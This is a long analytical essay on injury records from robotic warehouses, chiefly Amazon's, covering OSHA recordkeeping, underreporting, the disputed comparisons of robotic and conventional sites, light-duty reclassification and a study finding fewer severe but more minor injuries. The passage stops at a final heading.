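# Injury and incident records from robotic warehouses as evidence about the safety of learned robots

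## How robotic warehouses work and how injuries are counted

In a robotic warehouse, machines move the stock so that people do not have to walk to it. Online retailers usually use a goods-to-person system, in which robots carry shelves or bins to a worker who stays at one station. Valle and Beasley (2020), in *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers*, trace the design to 1987 and count more than thirty suppliers. Their standard example is Amazon, which by 2019 ran over 100,000 such robots in 26 of its roughly 175 fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff store goods and fill customers' orders. US law requires most employers to record their workers' injuries, so there are extensive records about people who work beside robots.

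Most of those robots follow routes that conventional software computes. A newer kind of robot runs on a learned policy, a model trained on data that turns camera images and other inputs, often including an instruction, into movements. Because no engineer specifies the movements in advance, it is hard to predict what the robot will do when someone reaches across it. Some warehouse robots already use learning. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) describes vehicles that use neural networks or reinforcement learning to plan a way around an obstacle. That is a narrower job than grasping, lifting and carrying, and general-purpose robots that do all three under a learned policy have spent little time near people. We might learn something about these robots from the older fleets, but how much depends on what hurt the workers in those warehouses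 and how much of it their employers recorded.

### A shift at the station

The mobile robot is a small battery-powered vehicle. It drives under a pod, the shelf unit that holds the stock, raises a platform to lift the pod off the floor, and carries it to a station. Robots without a load can travel beneath parked pods, which keeps the aisles clear for robots carrying one. At the station, the pods queue to pass the worker. Software has already assigned orders to stations and selected which pods to bring.

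A pod stops with one face towards the picker, and a light, voice prompt or other signal identifies the item. The picker finds it and puts it into one of several bins, each of which holds a single customer's order. If other open orders need something from the same face, the picker takes that too. Then the pod moves off and the next one in the queue takes its place. When a bin is finished, it leaves on a conveyor and an empty one replaces it. To stow items, workers take them from a tote at the workstation, turn, and place them in the pod, according to a 2024 report by majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.

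In a conventional warehouse, as Keith and La describe it, a worker receives an order, walks through the building to take each item off a shelf, and puts it in a container. Some firms instead assign each worker a zone. Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of Amazon, wrote to its chief executive that some aisle workers walk more than 10 miles a day.

The robots remove most of that walking and much of the carrying. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that employers and safety specialists said this reduces fatigue and with it the risk of strains and accidents. The audit also reports that workers now spend more time standing in one spot and picking item after item, which carries its own injury risk.

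If an aisle picker spends half the shift walking and half reaching into shelves, removing the walking doubles the number of reaches per hour, even if the speed of each reach stays the same. Walking is tiring, but it also rests the shoulder. One of GAO's interviewees made a similar point about informal breaks, which workers lose when automation leaves them with a single task. An internal Amazon study of people picking from robotic shelves set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every nineteen seconds without breaks, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

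GAO also asked workers, and 35 of the 57 warehouse workers who answered said that automation usually made it harder to work safely. This is weak evidence about warehouses in general, because GAO recruited mostly through advocacy organisations and 77% of the warehouse respondents worked for one company.

### Being struck and being paced

Robots can injure people through physical contact, for example when a pod tips onto a worker, a vehicle runs over a foot or an arm closes on a hand. These collisions happen at a specific time and place and involve an identifiable machine, and engineers have familiar remedies such as fences, scanners and protective stops.

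A pace-setting system is machinery or software that determines how soon the next task reaches a worker. It can harm workers without going near them. If the next pod is always waiting, and a manager compares the worker's actual rate (items handled per hour) with an expected rate, the worker has a reason to keep reaching when their shoulder hurts. Back strains can therefore increase even if every robot works properly and stops at the correct distance from people. Pacing can also help workers. GAO cites research on programming robots to adjust how quickly they bring goods, so that people can pick more comfortably.

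National injury statistics roughly follow this distinction. In GAO's analysis of 2021–22 data, "overexertion and bodily reaction", which covers heavy effort, repetition and awkward posture, caused about half of the serious injuries in general warehousing. Contact with objects and equipment, which covers being hit by a forklift or a falling box and presumably by a robot, caused about half as many. Musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), meaning damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints, made up 49% of serious injuries. They occurred at an estimated rate of 2.36 per 100 full-time workers, compared with 0.49 across private industry. These figures don't isolate the effect of robots, since they include injuries in warehouses without any. But a safety case that covered only collisions would leave out the larger part of the harm.

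The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots. It also has no ergonomics standard, because Congress struck down its ergonomics rule in 2001. To act on repetition or pace, inspectors must use the general duty clause, which requires more evidence than a specific standard would. From fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA cited warehouse and delivery firms for 2,506 violations, 11 of which concerned ergonomics.

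### The forms

OSHA's system uses three forms, which employers fill in themselves. Form 300 is a log with one line per case, giving the worker's job title, the date, the place, a short description and the most serious outcome. Form 301 is an incident report that describes each case in more detail. Form 300A is an annual summary that gives the total number of cases, the average number of employees and the hours they worked.

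For years most of this stayed in the employer's files. Now much of it goes to OSHA electronically. Under the rules for 2026 data, which employers must submit by March 2, 2027, workplaces with 250 or more employees that have to keep records file the summary, and so do those with 20 to 249 employees in designated industries, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026) sets out. Workplaces with 100 or more employees in certain industries must also file the case-level data from Forms 300 and 301. OSHA publishes most of it after removing personal details. (Separately, an employer must send a Severe Injury Report when an injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye.)

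For 2024, OSHA received summaries from 392,735 workplaces, covering 1,478,310 cases, and individual reports on 688,575 of those cases. Transportation and warehousing accounted for 26% of the individual reports, and general warehousing for 30% of that share, or around 54,000 cases. This is a lot of data by the standards of robot safety research, but OSHA warns that it does not validate what employers submit.

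The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) separately surveys a sample of employers for the same kind of information and uses the responses to estimate national figures. GAO's percentages come from that survey. Both sources depend on what employers entered in their logs.

### Recordable, lost-time, serious

A work injury is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work, transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. A few diagnoses, such as a fracture or a punctured eardrum, are recordable even without any of these outcomes. The federal rule, eCFR's *General recording criteria*, gives a complete list of the treatments that qualify as first aid, so whether an injury is recorded often depends on whether its treatment is on that list.

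If an on-site clinic treats a picker's sore shoulder with an ice pack, a massage and over-the-counter painkillers at the normal dose, the case stays out of the injury log, because all of these are first aid even if a doctor provides them. If the clinician recommends physical therapy, or the same painkiller at prescription strength, the injury becomes recordable. If the clinician rules out overhead reaching for a week, and the picker normally reaches overhead at least once a week, it becomes a restricted-work case. If the clinician also sends the picker home for the next day, it becomes a lost-time injury, which is a recordable injury that keeps the worker away for at least one day, not counting the day of the injury.

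"Serious injury" here means a recordable injury that leads to days away from work, restricted duty or a job transfer. GAO uses the term in the same sense, and official tables label the category DART. Lost-time injuries are the subset that lead to days away. An employer can therefore lower its lost-time count by giving injured workers light duty instead of time off, without changing its serious-injury count. In 2024, 84% of the individual reports from transportation and warehousing were serious in this sense, compared with 66% across all sectors.

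To compare workplaces of different sizes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives a formula:

injury rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. A warehouse with 158 serious injuries over 4 million hours has a rate of (158 × 200,000) ÷ 4,000,000 = 7.9. GAO estimated that in 2022 there were 4.8 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in general warehousing and 1.7 in private industry as a whole.

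The injury rate is simple to calculate, but choosing what to compare it with is harder. In the Bureau's worked example, a fictitious manufacturer with 3.5 recordable cases per 100 workers looks somewhat better than its industry, at 4.5, and far better than firms of its size, at 6.5. The dispute over Amazon involves similar choices. Senate HELP Committee staff accuse the company of making misleading comparisons, while Amazon, in its published reply, calls the main premise of their report "fundamentally flawed".

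The denominator also matters because it counts hours worked, and robots change how much a person handles in an hour. If a goods-to-person system doubles the number of items each worker actually handles per hour and cuts injuries per item by a quarter, injuries per hour rise by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). The firm can then truthfully report fewer injuries per item even though the job has become more dangerous for the worker. Someone considering a job there should care about the hourly figure, because workers are paid for their time.

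### What the forms leave out

These records leave out near misses, which are events that could have injured someone but did not. If a robot brakes late and a worker jumps clear, the employer has no injury to log. The records also exclude first-aid cases by design, so they miss much of the early soreness that precedes a lasting strain.

There is no field for robots either. When OSHA studied robot injuries in 2024, it had to search the written narratives, and it did so only for manufacturing. It found 550 incidents, half of them in motor vehicle and parts manufacturing. Many of the acute injuries occurred during cleaning and maintenance. In one incident, a worker clearing an alarm lost his balance and grabbed a robot's track. The robot returned to its home position and severed his thumb. In another, a worker hurt his groin while moving robotic equipment that weighed about 100 kilograms. Both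 count as robot incidents, but only the first is much evidence of how robots behave. In warehouses, the more common error is probably to leave out a robot that contributed to an injury. If a stower's wrist gives out after months at a pod station, the injury may well be recorded as "sprained wrist", with no mention of a robot.

The forms also have no column for musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs). OSHA adopted one in 2001, but it never took effect, and the agency dropped it in 2003. As of September 2024, restoring it was still on OSHA's long-term agenda. Inspectors told GAO that the short descriptions on the forms, some of which employers choose from a drop-down menu, often name the injury but not its cause.

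Injury records also omit the worker's rate, both actual and expected. An injured picker who still performs every routine task but handles fewer items does not count as restricted, so the records don't show even a slowdown caused by the injury. Anyone who wants to test whether working faster causes injuries has to get the speed data from the company.

### Injuries that nobody records

Injuries that belong in the log often fail to reach it, first because workers don't report them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found twenty US studies on underreporting by workers alone. In GAO's survey, warehouse workers described 78 injuries and had not told their employer about 21 of them. They had not reported 13 of 34 cases of pain and soreness from regular duties, but only 1 of 10 muscle, ligament or tendon injuries from a particular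 event. Most often they thought the injury was not severe enough, and some feared retaliation. The sample is small and not representative, but the difference makes sense, since an ache is easier than a fall to dismiss as part of the job.

Employers also leave some injuries unrecorded. Some want to avoid inspections or higher insurance premiums, and others cannot tell whether a bad back came from work or from weekend sport. In 2023 OSHA cited Amazon over a warehouse in Castleton, New York, after finding that the on-site clinic had not referred injured workers to outside doctors when it should have. Sara Wuellner and Polly Phipps, whose 2017 research GAO cites, gave employers in four states hypothetical cases and concluded that many may over-record minor cases while under-recording missed days.

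One way to measure the undercount is to match two independent lists of injuries. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that did this in six states, linking individual cases in the BLS survey to workers' compensation claims. The BLS data missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and an estimated 69,000 appeared in neither. Researchers have to infer that last number from the overlap between the lists. If one list contains 70% of the cases on the other, they can assume that it contains about 70% of all cases. But if the same injuries tend to be missing from both lists, for example because the worker told no one, the true number of missing cases is higher. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, cite a high-end estimate from Leigh and colleagues (2004) that as many as 70% of occupational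 injuries are absent from administrative databases. GAO, more cautiously, treats the extent of the undercount as unknown.

Injury data are also incomplete because many establishments have not filed their required annual reports. The Labor Department's inspector general found that an average of 59% did not submit them between 2016 and 2020, and that OSHA could not tell which establishments had to, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). Submissions have risen steadily since 2016, so the gap may have narrowed.

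Comparisons of injury records from robotic and conventional warehouses may be misleading because the two kinds of site may miss different shares of their injuries. Goods-to-person work replaces walking and carrying with repetitive movement, and soreness from repetition is what workers report least, which would make robotic sites look safer than they are. Access to on-site clinics, which can affect how many injuries are recorded, may also differ. The Senate staff toured a fulfilment centre of over 1.1 million square feet with a whole floor of robotic processes and an on-site first-aid clinic, and a delivery station less than a fifth of that size with neither. Two buildings can't show whether robots and clinics often go together, but if they do, a difference in recorded injuries could come from the robots, the clinics, or both.

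## Reveal's leaked records and the dispute over Amazon's injury rates

Injury logs have no field for robots, so comparing robotic with conventional warehouses requires injury counts for each building and a list of the buildings that have robots. The first large comparison of this kind came from Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting. *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020) used leaked company records and reported a serious injury rate more than 50% higher at robotic sites than at similar sites without robots. A union coalition later reported a similar gap. Amazon has since published figures showing lower rates at robotic sites, although Amazon and its critics mostly agree on how many injuries the company recorded.

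### The leaked records

In 2019, Reveal's reporters asked hundreds of current and former Amazon employees to request the injury logs from their own warehouses, and obtained records for 23 of the company's 110 fulfilment centres, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the project. Workers at sites with many injuries may have been more willing to help, so the sample could have exaggerated the problem. The 2020 leak largely avoided this bias because it contained weekly injury numbers from 2016 through 2019 for more than 150 warehouses. It also included monthly bulletins from the company's safety team to site managers.

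In 2019 the fulfilment centres recorded 14,000 serious injuries, or 7.7 per 100 workers. That was 33% above the 2016 rate and nearly double the industry figure. Reveal uses "serious" in the same sense as GAO. Amazon had aimed to cut its rate by 20% in 2018 and by 5% in 2019, but the rate rose in both years. To compare centres with and without robots, Reveal used only the most common type of fulfilment centre, which ships small and medium-sized items. Including other types would have mixed the effect of robots with the effect of handling larger items such as furniture.

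Reveal attributed the gap to the faster pace expected of workers at robotic sites. Dave Clark, Amazon's operations chief, had shown off the new robots at a warehouse in Tracy, California, in 2014 and called the change "better for everybody" because workers would no longer have to walk the floor. Amazon had expected pickers to handle about 100 items an hour, but at robotic sites the expected rate went as high as 400, or one item every nine seconds. If each item takes one movement, 400 an hour is about twice the limit of 1,940 movements per ten-hour shift that one of Amazon's internal studies set. Many pickers may have worked more slowly, since 400 was the top of the range and an expected rate, not a measured one. A former senior operations manager told Reveal only that expectations "more than doubled".

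The site with the highest rate of serious injuries in 2019 was BFI3, a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, with 22 per 100 workers. Cecilia Hoyos, who had worked there since it opened, said that standing at a station for ten hours was harder on her body than walking had been. Yet the hip injury that put her off work for months came after she had spent shifts unloading trailers by hand. Austin Wendt, who ran the site's first aid clinic, described people heaving bags of dog food and cat litter all night. BFI3 is therefore better evidence about a fast, badly run warehouse that has robots than about pod stations. Gizmodo, working from Reveal's data, also lists high rates at sites without robots in Redlands, North Las Vegas, Fall River and Tracy (presumably a different Tracy building from the one Clark presented).

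Some of the bulletins are more informative than the interviews, because Amazon wrote them for its own managers. In one, Amazon attributed 74% of the 2018 injuries among stowers and pickers at robotic warehouses to ergonomic causes such as repetition and bending. Others described a pilot that reduced injuries by rotating workers between jobs, and another that blocked off the highest and lowest shelves. Half of the rotation sites suspended the pilot for the week of Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, and five of the six shelf sites suspended theirs in the run-up to it. None of the dozens of safety initiatives in the bulletins involved lowering the expected work rate.

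Still, a gap between two groups of buildings doesn't prove that the robots caused it. Robotic sites may have been newer and larger, with more inexperienced staff. According to a June 2019 bulletin, each robotic site in one northeastern region was taking on 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal employees before Prime Day. The bulletin classed both the influx and the mandatory overtime as "high-risk situations". Amazon argues that people get hurt more often in their first months. Reveal didn't adjust for any of this. I would be surprised if turnover explained the whole 50%, since the gap appeared in all four years and Amazon's own staff expected repetition to cause injuries, but its share can't be worked out from the records.

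When Reveal asked Amazon about the finding, the company did not address it and repeated that robotics and automation were "making jobs safer and more efficient".

### The union coalition's count

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions that campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, repeated the comparison in *Primed for Pain* (2021), using the summaries that Amazon files with OSHA. Like Reveal, it looked only at sites that ship small and medium-sized items. In 2019, sites with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% more than the 5.1 at sites without them.

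The two results are close, but they are not independent, because both rely on records from Amazon's own sites. The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* explains that the coalition also took most of its list of robotic buildings from Reveal and filled the gaps with local news stories about warehouse openings. A mistake in Reveal's list would therefore affect both results.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers who fell short of its productivity measures, and it brought back a revised version of the system that October. The gap in serious injury rates between robotic and non-robotic sites shrank to 14% in 2020, then widened to 28% in 2021, when robotic sites had 7.3 serious injuries per 100 workers and the others had 5.7. The coalition takes this as a sign that the robots cause injuries mainly by speeding up work, and the pattern is consistent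 with that. But the pandemic also changed what customers ordered, how far apart people stood and who was willing to come to work, any of which could have affected the two kinds of site differently.

By 2021 the comparison also had a small control group, with only 14 sites without robots and 55 with them. A bad year at one or two of the 14 could change their combined injury rate considerably. That rate rose from 5.1 in 2019 to 5.7 in 2021, so the gap narrowed partly because the conventional sites got worse.

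### Amazon's figures for robotic sites

Amazon told GeekWire that in 2022 its robotic sites had recordable injury rates 15% lower, and lost-time rates 18% lower, than its non-robotic sites. Amazon has also published the same comparison with robotic sites as the baseline, which puts the rates at non-robotic sites 18% and 21% higher.

The coalition's robotic figures stop at 2021 and Amazon's cover only 2022, so the two sides have not published comparisons for the same year. Both could be right. Amazon had changed its stations in the meantime, adding height-adjustable tables and software that directs more picks to between thigh and shoulder height. It had also installed robotic arms that sort packages, so a robotic site in 2022 was not quite the same as one in 2016. Still, moving from 28% worse to 15% better in a single year would be a remarkable change, and differences in method probably account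 for some of it.

One possible explanation is building type. The coalition compared only sites that handle small and medium-sized items. Amazon's published comparison had no such limit, and if its non-robotic group includes warehouses for bulky goods, the robotic sites would look safer because their workers lift lighter items. Amazon didn't tell GeekWire how many sites were in each group, and it has not published the same split for earlier years. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the robots caused the difference.

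The other possible explanation for the differing rates is the type of injury each side counted. Amazon reported recordable and lost-time rates, while the coalition reported serious injuries, which include those that put workers on light duty. This difference matters more at Amazon than at most firms.

### Light duty and lost time

In August 2019 Marla Corson, Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses, described a scheme called "temporary light duty" in an email that Reveal obtained. Injured workers who could not do their normal jobs would do other work, such as tagging photos to train machine-learning software or working for a partner nonprofit. Corson wrote that the scheme could cut lost-time injuries and workers' compensation costs by 70%. Months later, an Amazon vice president told senators that the company did not create light-duty work to avoid recording lost time.

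Amazon's US lost-time injury rate fell by 69% between 2019 and 2022. By 2023 the company put the fall at 75%, alongside a 28% fall in recordable injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* reports that the light-duty rate rose by 77% from 2019 to 2023, from 2.7 to 4.8 per 100 workers. Adding the two categories, using the counts the coalition reproduces, gives about 7.8 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019 and 6.1 in 2023. That fall of a little over a fifth is a real improvement, but much smaller than 75%.

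Amazon objects to calling this category "serious" because OSHA doesn't define the word that way and the category includes mild strains that leave workers able to do most of their usual tasks. It considers lost time a better measure of the worst injuries. The objection is fair for individual cases, but in 2023 the average light-duty case at an Amazon warehouse kept the worker from their regular job for 56 days, compared with 37 at other firms' warehouses, and 9% of Amazon's seriously injured workers spent at least six months on light duty. The 56 days could partly reflect how Amazon's light-duty scheme works, since a firm with plenty of these posts might leave people in them longer, but most of these cases still don't sound like mild strains.

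An 18% lower lost-time rate at robotic sites could mean that robots prevent serious injuries, or that managers at those sites, where Corson was in charge of safety, used the light-duty scheme more. Similar explanations are possible for an academic study's finding that robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones.

### Twice the industry average, or slightly above it

Most of the public argument is about how Amazon compares with other companies, whether or not they use robots. For 2023 the coalition counted 6.1 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses and 3.0 at everyone else's. Amazon says its rates are not double the industry average. CBS News' *Amazon's worker injury rates still higher than 2020* shows that both sides published the same 2022 injury rate for Amazon's warehouses, about 6.9 per 100 workers, so they disagree about which companies to compare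 Amazon with.

Amazon reports a recordable rate of 6.96 for its US warehouses that year, which can be compared with four benchmarks from the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) and Amazon's own post.

| Comparison group | Recordable injuries per 100 workers | Amazon's 6.96 is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms' warehouses, 2022 | 4.1 | 70% |
| All US warehouses including Amazon's, 2021 | 5.5 | 27% |
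| Other firms' warehouses plus Walmart, Target and Costco, 2022 | 5.72 | 22% |
| US warehouses with over 1,000 workers, including Amazon's, 2021 | 6.7 | 4% |

Amazon uses the last two. It argues for adding Walmart, Target and Costco because they do similar work but report most of their injuries under industry codes other than warehousing. This is reasonable in principle, since a distribution centre's industry code doesn't affect its safety. But the coalition put Walmart's warehouses at 3.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2020, less than half Amazon's rate, and adding sites like those would lower the average. The increase from 4.1 to 5.72 must therefore come from Target, Costco or Walmart sites that the coalition left out. Amazon doesn't specify in its post which kinds of site it added, or whether any of them were shops.

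The benchmark for large buildings has a different problem, which is that it mostly measures Amazon. According to The Nation (2024), the National Employment Law Project, a labour advocacy group, found that Amazon accounts for 79% of employment in warehouses with 1,000 or more workers. With Amazon taken out, the group put the average at 3.8, against Amazon's 6.5. Suppose those two rates applied to the large buildings. The average including Amazon would be

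0.79 × 6.5 + 0.21 × 3.8 ≈ 5.9

and Amazon would appear to be about 10% above average, when its rate is in fact 71% above everyone else's. The larger a firm's share, the closer it gets to being compared with itself. Amazon could reply that big buildings are more dangerous and deserve their own benchmark. But if most of the workers in big buildings are Amazon's, the high rate in big buildings can't be used to excuse Amazon's. More than half of its warehouses had fewer than 1,000 workers in 2022 anyway.

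The average for all warehouses includes Amazon, which employed 35% of US warehouse workers in 2023. Amazon's serious injury rate was 6.1 and the rate at other warehouses was 3.0, which gives a combined average of roughly 4.1. Amazon's rate was therefore about 50% above the industry average but about 100% above the rest of the industry. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing between a job at Amazon and a job at another warehouse.

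Amazon has also compared its injury rate for one year with the industry's rate for the year before, because the federal averages come out late. Its 2023 rate of 6.5 was below the large-building benchmark of 6.8, but that benchmark was for 2022.

Industry codes also affect Amazon's side of the comparison. When it filed its 2021 data, Amazon moved 393 facilities from the warehousing code to the one for couriers and express delivery. The coalition saw no discernible change in the work there. It kept these sites in its totals for Amazon, but followed Amazon's new codes when comparing the company with other warehouses. Under the courier code, Amazon compares itself with UPS and FedEx. Its 2022 rate under that code was 6.87 recordable injuries per 100 workers, lower than UPS's 8.71 and FedEx's 7.59. Its lost-time rate of 3.57 was higher than UPS's and lower than FedEx's.

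### Where the trend starts

Both sides also choose a starting year that suits them. Amazon measures from 2019, when its recordable rate peaked at 9.0 per 100 workers. The coalition measures from 2020, when the rate dropped to 6.6 during the pause in discipline. The 2023 rate of 6.5 was 28% lower than in 2019 but less than 2% lower than in 2020.

The coalition starts from 2020 because it was the last full year before Amazon promised, in 2021, to halve its rate by 2025. That is fair for holding the company to its promise, but 2020 was too unusual a year to be a good baseline for whether the warehouses are getting safer. The rate fell 18% from 7.9 in 2021 to its 2023 level, which is probably the least misleading of the three comparisons.

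### Injuries missing from Amazon's logs

Amazon attributes its high injury rates to recording injuries more honestly than other companies do. Brian Huseman, its vice president of public policy, told senators in 2020 that the company had redesigned its record-keeping in 2016 to report every injury. Jay Carney, another senior executive, said on television that the change had "spiked the numbers". If Amazon does record injuries more fully than other firms, comparisons with them overstate how dangerous it is.

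Amazon's 2016 change in recording policy could explain part of the gap between the company and its competitors, since other warehouses do under-record injuries. It explains the trend less well, because a policy change would produce a jump around 2016, but the rate kept rising through 2019. It also can't easily explain why robotic sites had higher rates than non-robotic ones, because both followed the same policy.

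Amazon's logs also appear incomplete. OSHA found that a warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, had left out 26 cases over ten weeks in 2015, before the change. But in 2022 it found 11 unrecorded cases over six weeks at the Castleton, New York, site. From these counts, the coalition estimates about 135 missing cases a year at Robbinsville and nearly 100 at Castleton. Those estimates assume that the weeks OSHA examined were typical, which they may not have been if inspectors chose them because of complaints.

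The internal bulletins describe how an injury might stay off the log without anyone falsifying it. In early 2019, when the warehouse in Thornton, Colorado, had a high injury rate, its managers stopped using an outside clinic that they thought was performing poorly. They also planned to make "strong" use of on-site first aid. The replacement clinic advertised itself as "OSHA-Sensitive". Three people who treated patients there told Reveal that its directors instructed them to avoid any treatment that would make an Amazon worker's injury recordable, and a nurse practitioner recalled sending away a crying patient with an injured wrist. The clinic's owner denied pressing staff to do this and said that many employers want fewer recordable injuries. A 2023 OSHA investigation of a Missouri warehouse examined 862 cases in which the on-site clinic told injured workers to come back, and found that they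 returned 20 to 21 times on average.

Amazon told Reveal that it records every injury that meets or probably meets OSHA's criteria. It also says that its on-site staff aren't allowed to discourage anyone from seeking medical care, and that workers can see an outside doctor at any time. The company keeps an internal count that includes injuries it doesn't report to OSHA, and the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), citing the Senate investigation, describes a stark difference between the internal and reported rates. Some difference is legitimate because first-aid cases don't belong on the OSHA log, but how much depends on whether first aid was the right treatment.

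### Asking the workers

Worker surveys provide evidence of injuries that does not depend on the logs. *Pain Points* (2023), by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states. Of these, 41% said they had been injured on the job, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. In the coalition's online survey of 996 workers in February 2021, 42% reported missing work because of pain or injury from the job. Eight in ten of the injured workers blamed production pressure or speed.

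These shares look far higher than the recorded rates, but they cover a worker's whole time at the company, while the logs count cases per year. At 7 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, about 20% of workers would have had one after three years, if each year's risk is independent. So 41% is perhaps twice what we would expect from the logs. Some of the excess will be injuries that needed only first aid, and some will arise because injured people are more willing to answer a survey about injuries. Amazon dismissed the Chicago survey because it recruited through social media and had links to critics of the company. Neither survey's headline figures separate robotic sites from others.

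### Figures for 2024 and 2025

For 2024, the Strategic Organizing Center reported 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses and 3.0 at others. Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers that year and had 56% of the serious injuries. Across all of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites, the recordable injury rate fell from 6.5 in 2023 to 6.0 in 2024, but it rose at 396 of the 1,026 sites that reported in both years.

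Amazon published its 2025 data in March 2026. Recordable injuries fell by a further 16% under the US warehousing code and 19% under the courier code, while the warehouse lost-time rate was flat. If the coalition's combined rate of 6.0 fell by the same percentages, it would be about 5, the lowest since at least 2017 but still roughly 50% above the 3.3 needed to halve the 2020 rate.

Neither set of figures separates robotic from non-robotic sites. The coalition seems to have last compared the two for 2021, and Amazon for 2022. Amazon credits its robots with reducing lifting and pushing, and reports that its rate of musculoskeletal disorders has fallen by 43% in six years, but it breaks its results down by industry code. OSHA publishes injury counts for each site, so an outsider could redo the comparison with Amazon's current list of which buildings have robots and what they ship.

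## The study that found fewer severe and more minor injuries

Three business-school researchers, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, have also compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), they found that robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. These results don't fully match either side's. IBTimes UK was still quoting the 77% figure in October 2026, in *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*.

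These percentages could mean the job is safer or more dangerous overall, depending on how many injuries of each kind the conventional sites had and whether managers at both kinds of site would classify the same injury the same way.

### The sites and the two categories

The researchers used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, a short news summary. OSHA's public summaries can't have been their only source, because annual totals can't separate Prime Day from ordinary weeks, and the Strategic Organizing Center found only three Amazon facilities in OSHA's 2016 data. Reveal's leaked weekly records, which end in 2019, fit the study much better. Burtch and colleagues therefore probably worked largely from the same records as Reveal and got the 2020 figures elsewhere.

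*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from George Mason University, where Greenwood works, describes severe injuries as broken bones, traumatic falls and other incidents that make employees miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often lead to light duty or reassignment but not to time off. So "severe" appears to mean lost-time injuries, and "non-severe" to mean light-duty cases plus the remaining recordable injuries.

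These categories depend on whether the worker missed work, not on a medical assessment. A twisted ankle that keeps someone home for a day counts as severe, while a torn shoulder that puts someone on photo-tagging duty for two months counts as non-severe. Amazon's lost-time cases in 2020 kept workers away for an average of 46 days, while its light-duty cases in 2023 averaged 56 days. The years differ, but it would be a mistake to assume that the 77% increase in non-severe injuries consisted only of minor ones such as bruises.

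The abstract gives no confidence intervals for either percentage. With around 140 sites, the true changes could be noticeably larger or smaller than these estimates.

### Prime Day as a test of pace

Burtch and colleagues attribute the extra non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. Part of their evidence is that non-severe injuries at robotic sites rose especially sharply on Prime Day and during the winter holidays, when orders surge.

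The working-paper version, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" among its keywords. To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose the annual rate of minor injuries per 100 workers is 4 at conventional sites and 6 at robotic sites in an ordinary week, and 5 and 9 in a peak week. The rate rises by 1 at the conventional sites and by 3 at the robotic sites, so the peak adds 2 more at the robotic sites. Anything permanent about the robotic buildings, such as their size, affects both weeks and cancels out.

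Peak weeks also bring in inexperienced staff, and robotic sites may hire more of them. A third comparison, using lost-time injuries, can address part of this problem. Suppose these rose by 1 per 100 workers at both kinds of site. Anything that raises all injuries at robotic sites in peak weeks would have made lost-time injuries rise more there, so the 2 extra minor injuries per 100 workers would be harder to attribute to general disruption.

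The method can't remove the effect of a factor specific to minor injuries at robotic sites during peak periods. Seasonal hires who are new to pod stations might strain their wrists but not break bones. Managers who are short of staff before Prime Day might also prefer to keep injured workers on light duty, which would move cases out of the severe category in those weeks. The peak results are decent evidence that pace matters, but they don't show how much of the 77% it explains.

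The study's figures also leave out the mildest injuries if the researchers used recordable cases. ISHN's *Amazon Prime Day major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* cites a Senate report's figure of 45 out of 100 workers hurt during Prime Day 2019, which includes injuries such as bruises that Amazon didn't have to disclose. This is almost certainly an annualised rate, equivalent to a little under one worker in 100 for that week, since otherwise nearly half the workforce would have been hurt in a few days.

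### What workers wrote online

The researchers also analysed thousands of posts by Amazon warehouse workers, apparently from Reddit and similar forums. Workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (a fulfilment centre without robots). They also said they were expected to meet rates that were in some cases two to three times those at conventional sites. Some reported burnout, and others said the repetition made them "zone out".

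The posts support the idea that one change in the job could reduce severe injuries while increasing minor ones. Workers who lift and walk less have fewer chances to fall or drop something heavy, but reaching more often each hour could strain their shoulders. The expected rates also match what a former Amazon manager told Reveal. But nobody can check an anonymous poster's actual speed, and people who post about their jobs may be unusually unhappy or keen. The posts are better evidence of what Amazon expected than of what caused any injury.

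### Does this contradict Reveal?

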